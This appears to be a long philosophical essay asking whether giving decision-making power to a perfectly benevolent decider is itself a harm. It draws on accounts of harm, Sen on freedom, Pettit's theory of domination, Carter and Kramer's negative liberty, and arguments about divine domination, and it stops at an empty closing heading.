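# Whether giving up decision-making power is itself a harm, even when the decider is perfectly benevolent

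## The question, and the difference between a harm, a wrong and a bad result

Moral and political philosophers disagree about whether a person loses anything when someone else makes her decisions for her. Most of the familiar reasons for making one's own decisions concern risk. Other people know less about a person's tastes and plans than she does, they usually care less about how her life goes, and they may be tempted to use power over her for their own benefit. The question is whether she would still have any reason to make her own decisions if the other decider had none of these faults.

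Instrumentalism is the view that who decides matters only for its effects, so a person with a good enough decider loses nothing. On the intrinsic-harm view, being subject to another's decisions is bad for a person in itself. On positions in between, the person is not harmed but suffers something else, such as a wrong or a loss of freedom.

### Ann and her decider

Suppose Ann gives a decider, which may be a person or an institution, the power to choose her job, where she lives, what she spends and which medical treatments she has. The decider is perfectly benevolent, meaning that it aims only at her good and is never wrong about it. Its choices are always at least as good for her as her own would have been. Whether it could choose badly, though it never does, is a separate question. Ann is its subordinate, meaning the person whose choices it has the power to make.

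A decision "at least as good" as Ann's own may be exactly the one she would have made, such as taking a job in the hospital laboratory near her parents. It may also be better, such as picking a doctor who spots an illness that her own choice of doctor would have missed. The first case is a clearer test of whether giving up the decision is itself a harm, because there is no improvement in the result to make up for a loss or hide it.

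In the simplest version of the story, the decider makes the choices and Ann lives with them. In another version, Ann goes on choosing for herself, and the decider could overrule her at any moment but never does. The decider then has standing power, the ability to settle someone's choices whether or not it uses that ability. In either version, Ann may or may not be able to take the power back. She also may or may not know about the arrangement, perhaps because she created it years ago by signing a form she mistook for something else.

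Each of these variants tests a different possible source of loss, and they can be combined. If Ann loses something only when the decider acts, the loss comes from the use of power rather than its existence. If she loses something only when she cannot take the power back, the loss depends on her lack of control over the arrangement. If she doesn't know about the decider, she cannot feel resentment, anxiety or shame about it, so any remaining loss cannot consist in how the arrangement feels to her. The most demanding combination is a decider that stands by without acting, that Ann cannot dismiss and that she has never heard of, because her days then look the same as they would without a decider.

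### Four complaints

Someone who objects to the arrangement may mean that it is bad for Ann, that it wrongs her, that it makes her unfree, or that it has bad effects. Each of these complaints can be true without the others, though people often treat them as one.

Something can be bad for a person even if nobody wrongs her. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin notes in *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012) that a storm or an avalanche harms its victims in the same sense as an attacker who causes similar injuries. A wrong is a breach of what others owe a person, and it need not add to the harm. In *Harm* (2015), Rabenberg discusses a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars. He thinks that she suffers a slight harm whether she loses the money by accident or to a thief, and that the theft affects only whether someone has wronged her.

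A person can be unfree without being wronged or made worse off. A traveller in quarantine is not free to leave, but the health authorities do not wrong her if they have good grounds, and she is better off for being confined if early treatment saves her life. There is also disagreement about what makes a person unfree. The economist Amartya Sen has defended a conception on which a person can have liberty over an issue because her preference settles it, even if she does not make the choice. Philip Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) examines this idea. In this sense, Ann would be free under a decider that always did what she preferred, but not under one that overrode her preferences for her own good. Other philosophers think the decider's power over her is enough to make her unfree, just as a slave is unfree even if a kind master never interferes.

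The arrangement may have bad side effects for Ann or for other people. Someone who never chooses may get worse at choosing, and neighbours who see her thrive may hand their own lives to worse deciders. Ann's story specifies how good each choice is but leaves these side effects open, so a strict test also has to assume that her judgment stays sharp, that nobody copies her, and that the arrangement lasts for the rest of her life.

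Keeping the complaints apart is useful in practice because people tend to "moralize" harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, describes how they more readily call an act harmful if they think it wrong or dislike the motive behind it. He cites Ben Bradley's example of a boulder that hits someone, which harms her in the same way whether it fell or someone pushed it. A reader who feels certain that the arrangement harms Ann may therefore be responding to a wrong. The feeling is evidence that something is amiss, but it is weak evidence about what kind of complaint she has.

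### Bad in itself, and bad for what it brings

Something is instrumentally bad for a person if it leads to something else that is bad for her, and intrinsically bad if it is bad for her even when nothing further comes of it. Losing one's keys is instrumentally bad because it can mean a cold hour on the doorstep, while the pain of a toothache is intrinsically bad. Goods can also be instrumental, intrinsic or both. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 2000) treats freedom as both, because having more of it matters in itself and also helps a person reach outcomes she values. Sen argues that people without political liberty are deprived even if their economic circumstances are favourable.

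According to Hanna's list, adapted from Bradley, an event has something harmful about it if it is intrinsically bad for a person, brings about something intrinsically bad for her, or prevents something intrinsically good for her. Such an event is harmful *pro tanto*, meaning as far as that feature goes. It is harmful overall only if its harmful features outweigh its benefits. Invasive surgery that saves a life is harmful *pro tanto*, because it is invasive, but beneficial overall.

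The intrinsic-harm view is best read as a claim about *pro tanto* harm. Someone who holds it can agree that Ann does well to hand over her medical choices if she gains ten healthy years. The view implies only that handing them over still harms her in one respect, even if the gain outweighs that harm. An instrumentalist denies that it harms her at all in a case where it has no bad effects.

### Harm as a comparison

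*A Simple Analysis of Harm* names two accounts of harm as the most prominent, and one of them is the counterfactual comparative account. In the wording that Carlson (2018) treats as standard, an event harms a person overall just in case she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Let H be the handover of Ann's choices, and let W stand for how well her life goes as a whole. Then:

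H harms Ann overall if and only if W(without H) > W(with H).

"Without H" refers to the possible world that is most like the actual one except that the handover does not occur. The size of the harm is the difference between the two values.

To apply the formula, divide Ann's well-being into two parts. Let R be the value for her of everything that her choices lead to, such as her job, her health and her savings. Let s be the value for her, if there is any, of not being subject to a decider. If the two simply add up, her life has the value R(own) + s without the handover and R(decider) with it. The handover therefore harms her overall exactly when

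s > R(decider) − R(own).

On this account, the whole dispute about harm is about whether s is zero. In the story, the right-hand side is never below zero, so if s is zero, as instrumentalists believe, no handover of this kind can harm Ann. If s is above zero and the decider picks what she would have picked, the right-hand side is zero and she is worse off by s. If the decider improves on her choices by more than s, she still loses s but gains on balance.

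The comparative account can count s as something the handover does to Ann, even though s is not a later consequence in the way that a lost job would be, because the account does not require a chain of causes. *Explaining Harm* (Pitcovski 2022) ultimately rejects the account but credits it with handling events that constitute a harm without causing one. If self-rule is good for Ann, the handover is such an event, because it consists in the loss of self-rule.

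The comparison also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that if Ann had not turned to this decider, her domineering brother would have taken charge and mismanaged her affairs. The formula then compares her life under the decider with her life under her brother, and counts the handover as a large benefit. That is correct as a comparison of two deciders, but the question is whether having a decider is itself a harm. Hanna meets a related difficulty in a case from Alastair Norcross, in which a man chokes a philosopher and would otherwise have dismembered him. Taken at face value, the formula makes the choking a benefit. For free acts, Hanna therefore compares how the victim fares with how he would fare in the closest world in which the agent does not freely perform an act of that type, where the agent's more fundamental intentions determine the type. In the choking case, that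 is a world in which the man does not try to hurt his victim. For Ann, the relevant comparison is with a life in which she makes the choices herself and nobody else is in charge.

### What counts as Ann's good

An account of harm does not settle what goes into W in the formula. One of the requirements Rabenberg draws from Bradley is that such an account should not presuppose any particular theory of well-being. So the value of s has to come from elsewhere, and the main theories of well-being seem at first to give it different values.

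According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Ann then loses something only if she minds the arrangement or misses the pleasure of deciding, and if she doesn't know about it, she loses nothing. According to desire theories, her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she wants to run her own life, she loses something even if she never finds out, because a desire can go unfulfilled without her noticing. If she would rather be rid of decisions, she loses nothing and may gain. According to objective-list theories, certain things, commonly including friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. If self-rule is also on the list, Ann loses something whatever she feels, at least when the decider acts. When the decider only stands by, she still makes her own choices, so she loses something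 only if the list includes a further good that the arrangement takes away even then.

### Harm as a gulf between will and circumstances

Shiffrin rejects the comparative approach. She starts from the idea that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing equal or even larger benefits. This priority would be hard to explain if harms were only movements down a scale and benefits movements up it, so she looks for the explanation in the connection between harm and autonomy. On her account, as quoted by Rabenberg, a harm is a condition so "antithetical or foreign" to a person that it causes "a substantial clash or a severe gulf" between that condition and her will. Identifying a harm therefore requires no comparison with another possible life. An amputation that saves a patient from a worse fate is still a harm on this view, although the surgeon was right to perform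 it.

The two accounts can disagree about Ann in either direction. Suppose she badly wants to stay in the valley where she grew up, and the decider moves her to a city where she is healthier, richer and, by any measure of mood, happier. If well-being is pleasure, the move benefits her on the comparative account. On Shiffrin's account, it may harm her if she still wants to live in the valley, because her circumstances are now foreign to her will. Shiffrin makes a similar point about surgery. A patient whom doctors operate on without consent, purely to benefit her, may be glad of the result, all things considered, and still seem entitled to compensation for the harm.

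Suppose instead that Ann gave up her choices gladly and has never regretted it, and that self-rule is on the correct objective list of what makes a life go well. On the comparative account, she is worse off by s, and so harmed, whenever the decider merely matches her choices. On Shiffrin's account, she is not harmed, because her will and her circumstances do not clash.

Ann's ignorance is a problem for the account based on the will. If a clash requires an actual wish that the world frustrates, an arrangement Ann has never heard of may not clash with anything. Rabenberg raises the problem with the case of someone who breaks a sleeper's arm and mends it before she wakes. A defender can reply that a person's will includes her dispositions, so it is enough that she would object if she could. On this view the arrangement could still harm the ignorant Ann, but only if she would object on finding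 out. Rabenberg then describes a man so depressed that he has no wishes, actual or dispositional, and points out that breaking his arm still harms him. An Ann who had stopped caring who ran her life would be in a similar position, and anyone who thinks she has lost something will need a different account of what she has lost.

Rabenberg's other objection is even closer to the case of the benevolent decider. When a parent orders a child to stop playing in the mud, he says, the order clashes with the child's will but does not harm the child. If he is right, the decider could overrule Ann without harming her. But the example may be persuasive because it involves a child and the stakes are low. Shiffrin's definition requires a substantial clash or a severe gulf, and thwarting an adult's plan for where to live meets that requirement far more easily than stopping a child's game.

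Accounts of harm that don't refer to the will do not settle whether Ann is harmed. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* discusses a causal account alongside the comparative one, and lists Shiffrin among its defenders. On the causal account, an event harms a person by causing her to be in a bad state. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, proposes that a person is harmed if she is either worse off or badly off. Ann is neither in her work, money or health. Both accounts therefore imply that she is harmed only if subjection is itself a bad state, or if freedom from it is part of being well off. Instrumentalists deny both.

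### What "the same results" leaves open

The story assumes that the decider's choices turn out at least as well as Ann's own, but that depends on what counts as the outcome. Sen distinguishes the culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process and any exercise of freedom in it. Economists often praise markets for an efficiency that central planning cannot match, but Sen imagines a dictator who matches it while making every decision about production and allocation. Each person produces the same goods in the same way, earns the same income and buys the same things as she would in a market. The culmination outcomes are identical, but Sen argues that a person may still have very good reason to prefer the economy in which she makes her own choices.

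Sen's *Human Rights and Capabilities* gives a smaller example. Natasha decides, after reflection, that going out for the evening is the ideal thing to do. Self-appointed guardians of society think it unseemly and force her to stay in. She loses an opportunity, and they also interfere with how she decides. A second version separates the interference from the lost opportunity. If the guardians command her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but under compulsion. Ann is in much the same position when the decider assigns her the laboratory post she was about to apply for.

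Sen also draws on Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's study of slavery in the American South, which found that slaves' material consumption compared well with that of free farm labourers. After abolition, planters tried to rebuild their work gangs by offering wages more than double what the workers had received as slaves, and mostly failed. The freed workers were evidently turning down income for the sake of something else. But gang labour was brutal and the workers had every reason to fear their former masters, so the episode does not isolate the value of choosing. It is strong evidence that income leaves out much of what matters to people, but much weaker evidence that people are harmed by giving up decisions to someone who never mistreats them.

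Sen's distinction removes an ambiguity in the phrase "the same results". If it means the same comprehensive outcomes, Ann's arrangement can never have the same results as a life she runs herself, because who chose is part of the outcome. If it means the same culmination outcomes, the two lives can have the same results, and we can still ask whether giving up the decisions is itself a harm. Ann's story has to be read in the second way, with the job, the home, the money and the health held fixed while the process is free to differ. Instrumentalism also has to be a claim about culmination outcomes. Otherwise an instrumentalist could count the loss of choice as one more bad effect and agree with every opponent.

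None of this proves that the process has value for Ann, because including a fact in the comprehensive outcome doesn't show that it makes her life go worse. An instrumentalist can grant that most people would prefer Sen's market to his dictator and explain the preference by long experience of dictators who were neither wise nor kind.

The distinction is harder to apply in the variant where the decider only stands by. Ann deliberates, chooses and gets what she chose. An ordinary description of how she made her choices need not mention the decider, because it did nothing. Her life differs from an independent one only in that another party could have stepped in. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has to explain how a power that is never used can make her life worse or make her less free.

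## Domination: living under a power that is never used badly

Philip Pettit has given the best-known explanation of how an unused power can make a person unfree. He works in the republican tradition, a line of political thought that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Republicans in this tradition believe that a person is free when she does not depend on anyone else's will, and they call such dependence domination.

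### Pettit's definition

Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, first defines domination for a single choice. Another agent dominates a person in a choice to the extent that the agent can interfere in it on a relatively discretionary basis, meaning with little or no difficulty or danger. Each part of this definition affects whether Ann counts as dominated.

The dominator has to be an agent, such as a person, a company or a state. A flood can keep Ann from getting to work, but it does not dominate her. The agent also has to know about its power. An institution that has lost Ann's signed form does not dominate her until somebody finds the form. Ann does not need to know about the power. According to *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026), a person who discovers that someone used to have such a power over her learns that she was less free than she thought.

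A decider interferes in a choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. It removes an option if it cancels Ann's application for a hospital job. It replaces the option if it attaches a fine to the job, because the fine matters to her. It misrepresents the option if it tells her falsely that the hospital has filled the post. Offering Ann a bonus that she can refuse is not interference, because it only adds an option. But a decider can interfere with Ann while doing her good, because a bonus that she cannot refuse replaces the original option even if she is delighted with it.

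An agent can dominate someone merely by being able to interfere, even if it never does. Pettit calls this unused power "standby control." If an employer can fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her speak as she likes, she speaks with the employer's permission.

The agent must also be able to use the power at will, or nearly so. Republicans have traditionally called such power "arbitrary", which Pettit uses to mean "unchecked", whatever the quality of the decisions. A decider with excellent reasons for everything it does still has arbitrary power if nothing stops it from doing otherwise.

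In later work Pettit replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled" (Simpson 2017, *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*). Simpson gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. She would dominate him if she instead made him wait on her own judgment of what was good for him. Pettit holds that only external checks, or internal blocks that work like a phobia, can end domination. A kind character is not enough, but it is a further question whether an inability to choose badly would be.

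By this definition, a decider that Ann cannot dismiss dominates her even if it never acts. But Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, and in 2024 he lists how agreeable the decider finds intrusion as one factor affecting that degree. A decider that hated meddling would therefore dominate Ann less than one that enjoyed it. This fits awkwardly with his claim that goodwill makes nobody free, although he can say that goodwill reduces domination without ending it.

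### The kindly master

The Romans called the relationship between a master and a slave *dominatio*, and they considered a slave unfree no matter how much his master let him do. Algernon Sidney, an English republican executed in 1683, wrote that someone who serves the gentlest master is as much a slave as someone who serves the harshest. In the 1770s the Welsh minister Richard Price, defending the American colonists, argued that people under a master's power are not free, however fairly and kindly he treats them.

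Modern republicans have turned this thought into an argument against the view that freedom is simply the absence of interference:

1. A slave whose master never interferes with him is unfree.
2. Nobody interferes with this slave.
3. So a person can be unfree without interference.
4. What makes this slave unfree is his exposure to his master's unchecked power.
5. So anyone exposed to such a power is unfree to that extent, however kind its holder is.

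Step 3 follows from the first two premises. Premise 4 needs separate support, because many other features of slavery could explain why the slave seems unfree. The law lets his master sell him, his neighbours look down on him, and his children may be slaves too. Pettit himself quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined", meaning that several things would each be enough to make them wrong. Someone could therefore accept step 3 and deny that power over a person, by itself, makes her unfree.

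Pettit's modern example removes some of these features. In Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora Helmer lives in comfort with her husband Torvald, a banker who dotes on her. Nineteenth-century law gives him great power over what she may do, but he lets her have almost anything she wants. He does forbid her macaroons, which she eats behind his back. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, because she can do as she likes only while Torvald lets her.

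The example is persuasive, but it doesn't separate Torvald's power over Nora from the risk that he will use it badly. When he learns that she once forged a signature to borrow money, he declares her unfit to raise their children. Anyone familiar with the play knows that his indulgence had limits, and may judge Nora unfree for that reason.

Another of Pettit's arguments builds on a point by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If freedom meant only that nothing blocks what a person wants to do, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can close any of them. A person might keep the doors open by charming the doorkeeper, but Pettit thinks flattering the powerful no more makes a person free than learning to like prison does.

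This argument works well against Torvald, whose favour Nora has to keep, but it is weaker against a perfectly benevolent decider, which will not treat Ann worse for being rude.

### The eyeball test

Most people are subject to someone's discretion in small matters, such as where a host seats them at dinner. Pettit therefore distinguishes the domination of a choice from the domination of a person. A person is free if she has enough protection for her basic liberties, and as much as her fellow citizens have. These are the choices that matter most for living well in her society, such as speaking her mind, moving house, changing jobs and managing her own affairs. Ann's decider has power over several of them.

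Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, whatever they actually feel, so a timid citizen who fears a harmless neighbour passes and a slave who fears nobody still fails. It does not require perfect safety. If social pressure reliably keeps a rich man from bullying his neighbours, they may pass without any special law against it.

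Ann does not obviously fail the test. She has no good reason to fear a decider that will never choose badly, and deferring to it would not get her better treatment. Pettit could reply that needing another's permission is itself a reason for deference, even if permission is always given. But then the test would no longer independently support the definition, because only someone who already thinks that dependence matters would agree that Ann fails.

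### Carter and Kramer's reply

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a rival view, pure negative freedom. As Moen summarises it, a person is free to do something as long as no one prevents her from doing it, so someone else does not make her unfree merely by having power over her. Carter and Kramer still hold that domination usually reduces freedom, but only through its effects on what a person can do. This is their reply to the objection that their view seems to leave them unable to say anything about the kindly master.

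Part of the reply is that a threat can remove a combination of actions while leaving each action available separately. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, considers a bandit who says "Your money or your life". The victim can keep her money or walk away alive, but not both. Carter therefore measures a person's overall freedom by the sets of actions she could perform together.

Suppose a slave might do three things this week: speak his mind to his master on Monday, visit his brother on Tuesday and go to market on Wednesday. There are seven ways of doing one or more of these. If the master would lock him up for the rest of the week for speaking his mind, he could still do any one of the three, but he could not speak and then go out. That rules out three of the seven combinations. If he could avoid the punishment by flattering the master first, he could speak and then go out,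 but still not without the flattery.

On Carter's account, a slave is less free if his master would lock him up for speaking, even if the master never does anything or makes a threat. So Carter can explain why a slave who avoids all interference through caution and flattery is still less free than his neighbours.

Carter also weighs each combination by the chance that someone would prevent it if the person tried it. Suppose the master now acts on his moods instead of fixed conditions, and there is a 20% chance that he would block anything the slave tried. If we simplify Carter's measure by counting all seven combinations equally, the slave can expect 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 of them to be closed. The table compares him with a free neighbour whom nobody would obstruct.

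| Chance that the master interferes | Combinations closed, on average | Less free than the neighbour, for Carter and Kramer? | Less free than the neighbour, for Pettit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 of 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 0.7 of 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 0.07 of 7 | Very slightly | Yes |
| 0% | 0 of 7 | No | Yes, if the master could still interfere at will |

The accounts disagree outright only in the last row. Pettit accepts that a person has more reason to worry as interference becomes more likely. But he thinks the master's power itself gives her a separate reason for concern, which stays the same whatever the probability. In his view, reducing the chance of interference to zero removes only the worry about what the master will do.

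Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, describe what the last row would require. The master must be extremely unlikely to interfere whatever the slave does, to sell him or give him away, or to die without having arranged for his release. The master must also, for some private reason, decline to free him now. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", but accept that such a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else.

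The lack of realism matters less here, because the decider in Ann's story never harms her, by stipulation. But the story leaves open what the decider would do if she chose badly. Suppose she could take the laboratory job, move house or stop taking her heart tablets, and the decider would prevent only the last of these. Four of the seven possible combinations of these actions include stopping the tablets, so she has three left. She is then less free on Carter's measure too, even if she never wants to stop. The two accounts disagree about Ann only if the decider would let her do anything, including ruin her health, while keeping the power to stop her.

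Carter also thinks freedom has value as such, beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do. But he allows that this value may be purely instrumental. For example, a person who cannot predict what she will want in ten years has a reason to keep many options open. That reason hardly applies to Ann, because a decider that never errs would not close an option she would be better off having. Losing the bad options would be a loss to her only if freedom were valuable in itself.

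Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer's reply makes the slave's unfreedom depend on probabilities and contingent facts about his master, a drawback they accept. Pettit, by contrast, thinks that a slave is necessarily unfree. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether the two definitions of freedom lead to similar judgments because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. If they describe different things, intuitions about slaves are poor evidence about the last row, because every real slave has had reason to fear his master, and it is hard to imagine one who has no reason without still imagining some of that fear.

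### Whether such power is everywhere

If a power makes people unfree even when nobody is likely to use it, unfreedom may turn out to be too common. Carter and Shnayderman raise this objection against Christian List and Laura Valentini, who think that a person is free only if others do not constrain them across a range of nearby possible situations. They imagine a man, Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. They argue that, on List and Valentini's view, Mark is as unfree as a slave whose master leaves him alone.

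Pettit answers that Mark's wife cannot stab him without danger to herself, because the police would arrest her, so her power is not arbitrary. But this answer relies on other people to restrain her, and those people could also combine against Mark. Keith Dowding named this the coalition problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains: at any time, some group of people could stop any other person from doing what she is doing.

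Simpson develops the problem through the example of a slave with three masters. No single master is strong enough to interfere with him, but any two together are. If one of them is ready to attack, the slave is clearly at the mercy of the other two, since either could join in. Simpson argues that the slave is still unfree if all three are kind, because he does as he likes only with their joint permission.

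Simpson gives a more realistic case from rural India, where members of higher castes have lynched Dalits, whom they regarded as untouchable, for using a shared well. Suppose everyone in a village comes to reject caste, and a Dalit man now draws water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions protect him. Simpson argues that if a master's good character doesn't make a slave free, the villagers' good character doesn't make this man free either.

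Simpson thinks Pettit cannot deny that unorganised groups have such powers, because Pettit's theory needs citizens to keep their government in check, partly by being able to rise up together. If that ability counts as a power over the government, it also counts as a power over any single citizen. If it doesn't, nothing stops the government from dominating everyone. Niko Kolodny has raised a similar objection. He argues that, by Pettit's standard, a person cannot escape domination if she would suffer interference were every other will, individual or collective, to turn against her.

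If the objection is right, Ann was already dominated before she had a decider. In that case, handing over her choices did not make her dominated, though it might have made her more so.

Frank Lovett and Pettit say in a 2019 reply, which Pettit restates in 2026, that a crowd dominates someone only if its members know that the others would back them. In their example, a person walks into a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the rest would support him in taunting the newcomer or ordering her out, together they dominate her. If the customers would all happily join in but do not know this about one another, they do not yet have a power they could use at will.

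Lovett later distinguished latent teams, which have already solved the problem of acting together or are about to, from merely possible ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a professor in a lecture hall with a homeless man in an expensive restaurant. The students could drive the professor out, but none has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners can expect support from one another and from the staff if they want the man removed. The homeless man therefore has to take the diners' power seriously, while the professor can ignore the students' power.

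Pettit also distinguishes between its being possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with a person and its being possible *that* an agent with such a power will come into being. Only the first is domination. Kolodny had complained that republicans worry about an imaginary world instead of the actual one. Pettit replies that having power over someone is a fact about the actual world, even though describing it means saying what its holder could do. Kolodny also objects that a group's ignorance of its shared power is hardly an external constraint on the group, and that the power will probably come to light. Pettit grants that it may well come to light, but says this shows only that domination is likely to arise later.

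The distinction separates Ann's decider from a mob of her neighbours. The decider already exists, knows what it can do and needs nobody's help, whereas the mob is only something that might form. So the handover does put her under a power she was not under before.

It is less clear that the distinction answers Simpson. Citizens with a habit of protest may be a latent team against their government without being one against each neighbour. But whether they are a team against a neighbour depends on what they believe and expect of one another, so an ordinary person's freedom rests partly on her neighbours' convictions. Simpson welcomes this conclusion because he thinks freedom requires civic virtue. Pettit, however, would have to explain why many people's convictions can make someone free when one master's cannot. He could say that each villager is also held back by the others' refusal to join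 him, and that nothing comparable holds back a master who acts alone.

### Unfreedom and harm

Pettit defines domination as a relationship between agents. The definition implies nothing about how well the dominated person's life goes, and he wants it to be free of moral judgments, so that people can agree on who is dominated before they argue about whether it is wrong. He suggests that the domination of any choice may always be bad *pro tanto*, and considers domination clearly objectionable when it extends to a person's basic liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that theorists more often assume that domination is unjust than explain why, probably because their main examples are slavery, tyranny and patriarchy.

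Pettit argues that his conception of freedom is preferable to its rivals because it is more demanding and supports attractive ideals of a free person and a just state. These are good reasons for designing laws and institutions around it, especially for people who cannot tell in advance which masters will be kind. But they do not show that Ann, whose decider is certain to be kind, has a worse life than she would have without one.

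A republican who holds that Ann is unfree needs the intrinsic-harm view as a further premise to conclude that she is harmed. In the notation used earlier, domination would have to make *s* greater than zero. Hedonism rules this out when Ann doesn't know about the decider, but desire and objective-list theories allow it.

Pettit's claim that a power over someone gives her a reason for concern, however unlikely its use, is the most direct support for the premise. When the probability of use is zero, her concern must be that she acts with another's permission, since it can't be about what will happen to her. Someone who finds acting with permission bad in itself will think Ann is worse off. Carter and Kramer's reply shows that a person can fully understand the relationship, condemn it wherever it puts anyone at risk, and still not think it makes Ann's life worse.

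## Perfect benevolence: a decider who could not choose badly

Ann's decider never makes a choice that is bad for her. If domination requires a power that its holder can use at will, Ann's freedom may depend on whether the decider could make such a choice.

### Four deciders

Four hypothetical deciders all treat Ann equally well. The good-humoured decider is kind because it happens to be in a good mood. The principled decider is kind because of its settled character, which would have to change before it mistreated her. The incorruptible decider cannot intend anything bad for her. The answerable decider may have any character, but Ann can block its decisions or dismiss it.

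Republicans agree that the good-humoured decider dominates Ann, as a kindly master dominates his slave. According to Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, only some of them, including Pettit, also hold that power over someone can be wrong even when its holder is morally good. Their reasoning applies to the principled decider, which could mistreat Ann even though it never will, just as an honest person could lie. The answerable decider does not dominate her, because it can act only as she allows.

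The incorruptible decider is a harder case because "power" has two meanings. In the weaker sense, a decider has the power to do anything it would succeed in doing if it tried. The stronger sense also requires that it be able to try.

| Decider | Would it succeed if it tried to do something bad for Ann? | Could it try? |
|---|---|---|
| Good-humoured | Yes | Yes, and its mood may change |
| Principled | Yes | Yes, though it never will |
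| Incorruptible | Yes | No |
| Answerable | No, because she can stop it | Yes |

The choice of reading matters only for the incorruptible decider, which has the power to harm Ann on the weaker reading but not on the stronger one.

Ordinary usage somewhat supports the stronger reading. A man with a severe phobia of spiders has working hands and would succeed in picking up a spider if he tried. But if he cannot bring himself to try, most people would say he is unable to do it. Pettit also concedes that an internal block like a phobia can end domination, which fits the stronger reading. If a master with a phobia of interfering would not dominate his slave, it is hard to see why a decider that cannot will harm would dominate Ann.

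Pettit could answer that a phobia restrains a person's will, whereas the incorruptible decider's goodness is part of its will, so Ann still depends on what it wants. But this oddly implies that Ann would be freer under a decider that wanted to mistreat her and was too frightened to do so than under the incorruptible one.

The two readings disagree only about interference that would be bad for Ann. Suppose she accepts a night job that would damage her heart. The incorruptible decider can try to stop her and would succeed, and she cannot prevent it. It can also choose as it likes between two flats that would be equally good for her. The decider dominates Ann under Pettit's later definition on either reading, because she has no control over what it does for her good.

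Gheaus describes another definition, which Pettit also once defended, on which power dominates a person if it fails to track her well-being. On that definition, under the stronger reading, the incorruptible decider does not dominate Ann, because its power can never be used against her good. So anyone who thinks that this decider leaves her free has to reject both the control definition and the weaker reading.

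The one exception is when Ann has already picked the option that is best for her. The incorruptible decider cannot will to overrule her then, so on the stronger reading it has no power over that choice. If she always chose best, she would be entirely free under it. But her freedom would depend on her good judgment, and she would lose some of that freedom as soon as she began to make mistakes.

### God as a master

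Philosophers of religion have long discussed a being that fits the description of the incorruptible decider. According to classical theism, God is all-powerful, present everywhere, sovereign over the universe and dependent on nothing, and most classical theists add that God is perfectly good. Alimi (2025), in *Divine domination*, argues that such a God poses a problem distinct from the familiar problem of evil:

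1. The relationship between God and human beings is dominating.
2. Dominating relationships are unjust.
3. So the relationship between God and human beings is unjust.

Alimi finds the problem in the biblical Book of Job. To test Job's righteousness, God lets Satan kill his children, destroy his property and cover him with sores. Job's friends assume that God is punishing him. Job complains that he cannot get a fair hearing, because his accuser is also his judge and he has no higher authority to appeal to. A human ruler who was both accuser and judge would dominate Job too, but Job could at least try to fight or flee. Slaves in Haiti overthrew their masters, and others escaped from the American South. Job cannot overthrow or escape God, who is all-powerful and everywhere.

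Alimi thinks God would dominate people even if he never harmed them, so the argument does not depend on Job's suffering. God's goodness may even make the domination worse, because a person who believes he is perfectly good cannot in good conscience accuse him of injustice, and so cannot resist him by protesting. Ann would be in the same position if she knew her decider was never wrong. But an objection that would always be mistaken is not worth much to her, so this loss seems smaller than losing the standing to make a just complaint.

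One reply to Alimi is that people need God's rule as children need their parents'. Alimi answers with the case of a slaveholder who finds an abandoned black child in the woods before the American Civil War. He raises her as his slave, as gently as he can, and any other life open to her would be worse. She benefits, but the arrangement is still unjust. Another reply is that God's greatness justifies his rule, since people do things to laboratory rats that they may not do to one another. Alimi responds with the two species in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Even if the Eloi were nobler and more intelligent than the Morlocks, it would be unjust for them to enslave the Morlocks, who can recognise mistreatment and complain of it.

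A third reply, the most relevant to Ann, is that if God's benevolence is so robust that he cannot interfere with a person against her interests, his power puts nobody at risk, and the relationship may be harmless even if it is dominating. Alimi's main answer is that someone can be benevolent towards a person and still act against her interests. Suppose Diane seizes something scarce that she and her weaker sibling, Jack, both need. Their parent can love her and still take it from her and give it to Jack. God might likewise sacrifice one person's interests for other goods, and people cannot know his reasons well enough to predict when.

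This is a good answer about a God who cares for everyone, but it does not apply to Ann's decider, which aims only at her good. Alimi can still appeal there to the standard republican view that only external checks reduce domination, which supports the first premise. The second premise would still need a defence that doesn't depend on risk, and Alimi relies mainly on the claim that slavery is unjust because it is dominating. But slavery is unjust for many other reasons too, as Zuehl's remark about it suggests, and most of them are absent from Ann's case.

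Even if both premises are true, they show that Ann's relationship with her decider is unjust, not that it makes her life worse. The slaveholder example depends on this distinction, because the child is better off and still has a complaint. Alimi suggests that a solution might require God to give people the power to block his interference, which would make even an incorruptible decider answerable to them.

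### Whether to want such a ruler

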